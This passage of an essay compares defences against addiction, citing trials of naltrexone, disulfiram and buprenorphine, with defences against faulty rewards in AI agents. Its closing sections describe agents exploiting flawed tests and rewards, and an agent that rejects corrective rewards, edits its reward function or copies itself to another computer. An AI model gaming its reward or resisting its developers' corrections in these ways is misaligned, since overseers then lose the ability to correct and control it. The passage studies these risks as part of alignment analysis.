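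Naltrexone and disulfiram can both work, but less well than the theory might suggest. In a 2023 review of trials, Melissa McPheeters and colleagues found that about 11 people with alcohol problems have to take naltrexone to prevent one from returning to heavy drinking. In 1986, Richard Fuller and colleagues reported a year-long trial of disulfiram in 605 men. Some received a full dose, some a dose too small to cause a reaction, and some none. The proportion who stayed sober all year did not really differ between the groups: 19 per cent on the full dose, 23 per cent on the small dose and 16 per cent on none. Among men who drank again and attended every interview, those on the full dose drank on 49 days, compared with 75 on the small dose and 87 on none. Only about a fifth of the men took their treatment reliably.

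Disulfiram is difficult to test because it deters people from drinking mainly by making them fear the reaction it causes with alcohol. In a blinded trial, patients on a placebo fear that reaction too. Marilyn Skinner and colleagues pooled 22 trials in 2014 and found that disulfiram helped when patients knew what they were taking, but not in the blinded trials. We would expect this difference if the drug works mainly through fear, although unblinded trials also tend to exaggerate benefits.

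A person who wants to drink tomorrow can skip either pill tonight, so doctors sometimes ask a partner to watch the patient take disulfiram, or give naltrexone as a monthly injection. Opioid users must get through withdrawal before they can start the injections. In a 2018 trial with 570 opioid users, Joshua Lee and colleagues compared the injections with buprenorphine, which partly activates the receptors that naltrexone blocks. In the naltrexone group, 28 per cent never managed to start treatment, against 6 per cent in the buprenorphine group. Including those who never started, 65 per cent of the naltrexone group and 57 per cent of the buprenorphine group relapsed. Among those who did start, blocking the reward with naltrexone worked about as well as supplying a milder one with buprenorphine.

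### The same defences in an artificial agent

Most of what protects people has a possible counterpart in software. Dubey's agents already habituate, and an engineer could make reward shrink as a need is met. If the boat's reward for a target had shrunk with every hit, continuing to circle would have earned it less. A second, slower grader could test whether a model's code still works a month later, much as the gut provides a later check on taste. People can also watch an agent and switch it off.

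Planning agents can also have learned value functions, so in principle an agent could refuse to exploit a faulty test for the same reason that a person refuses heroin. But training normally continues. If the agent ever tries the exploit, the reward raises the agent's estimate of the exploit's value, and further training keeps fitting its values to the reward, including the reward's mistakes. *Reward Function Design* considers stopping these updates at some point so that a bad reward doesn't overwrite good values. It concludes that a single cut-off is too crude and that more selective versions might help, but they raise other problems, such as how the agent should extend its old values to new situations.

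People therefore depend on their reward signals too, but they have more defences against misleading ones than a typical agent does. A person has many signals, a body that can contradict some of them, other people, and years of learning before encountering most of the dangerous rewards. A typical agent has one signal and encounters its flaw during the training that forms the agent's values. Engineers could narrow that difference, though the case of the woman with the electrode suggests that a strong enough signal can defeat all of these defences at once.

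Developers may not want to give artificial agents the full human ability to reject rewards. We admire someone who takes naltrexone to treat an addiction because we agree that the addiction is bad. But a programmer who had written that person's reward function would see a learner disabling a reward it had judged to be bad. This would be welcome if the programmer had made a mistake. However, an agent that can refuse a faulty reward can also refuse a correct one, including a reward that its developers introduced to change its goals. *Reward Function Design* points out that it would be too late to correct an agent after it had carried out some plans, such as editing its reward function or copying itself to another computer.
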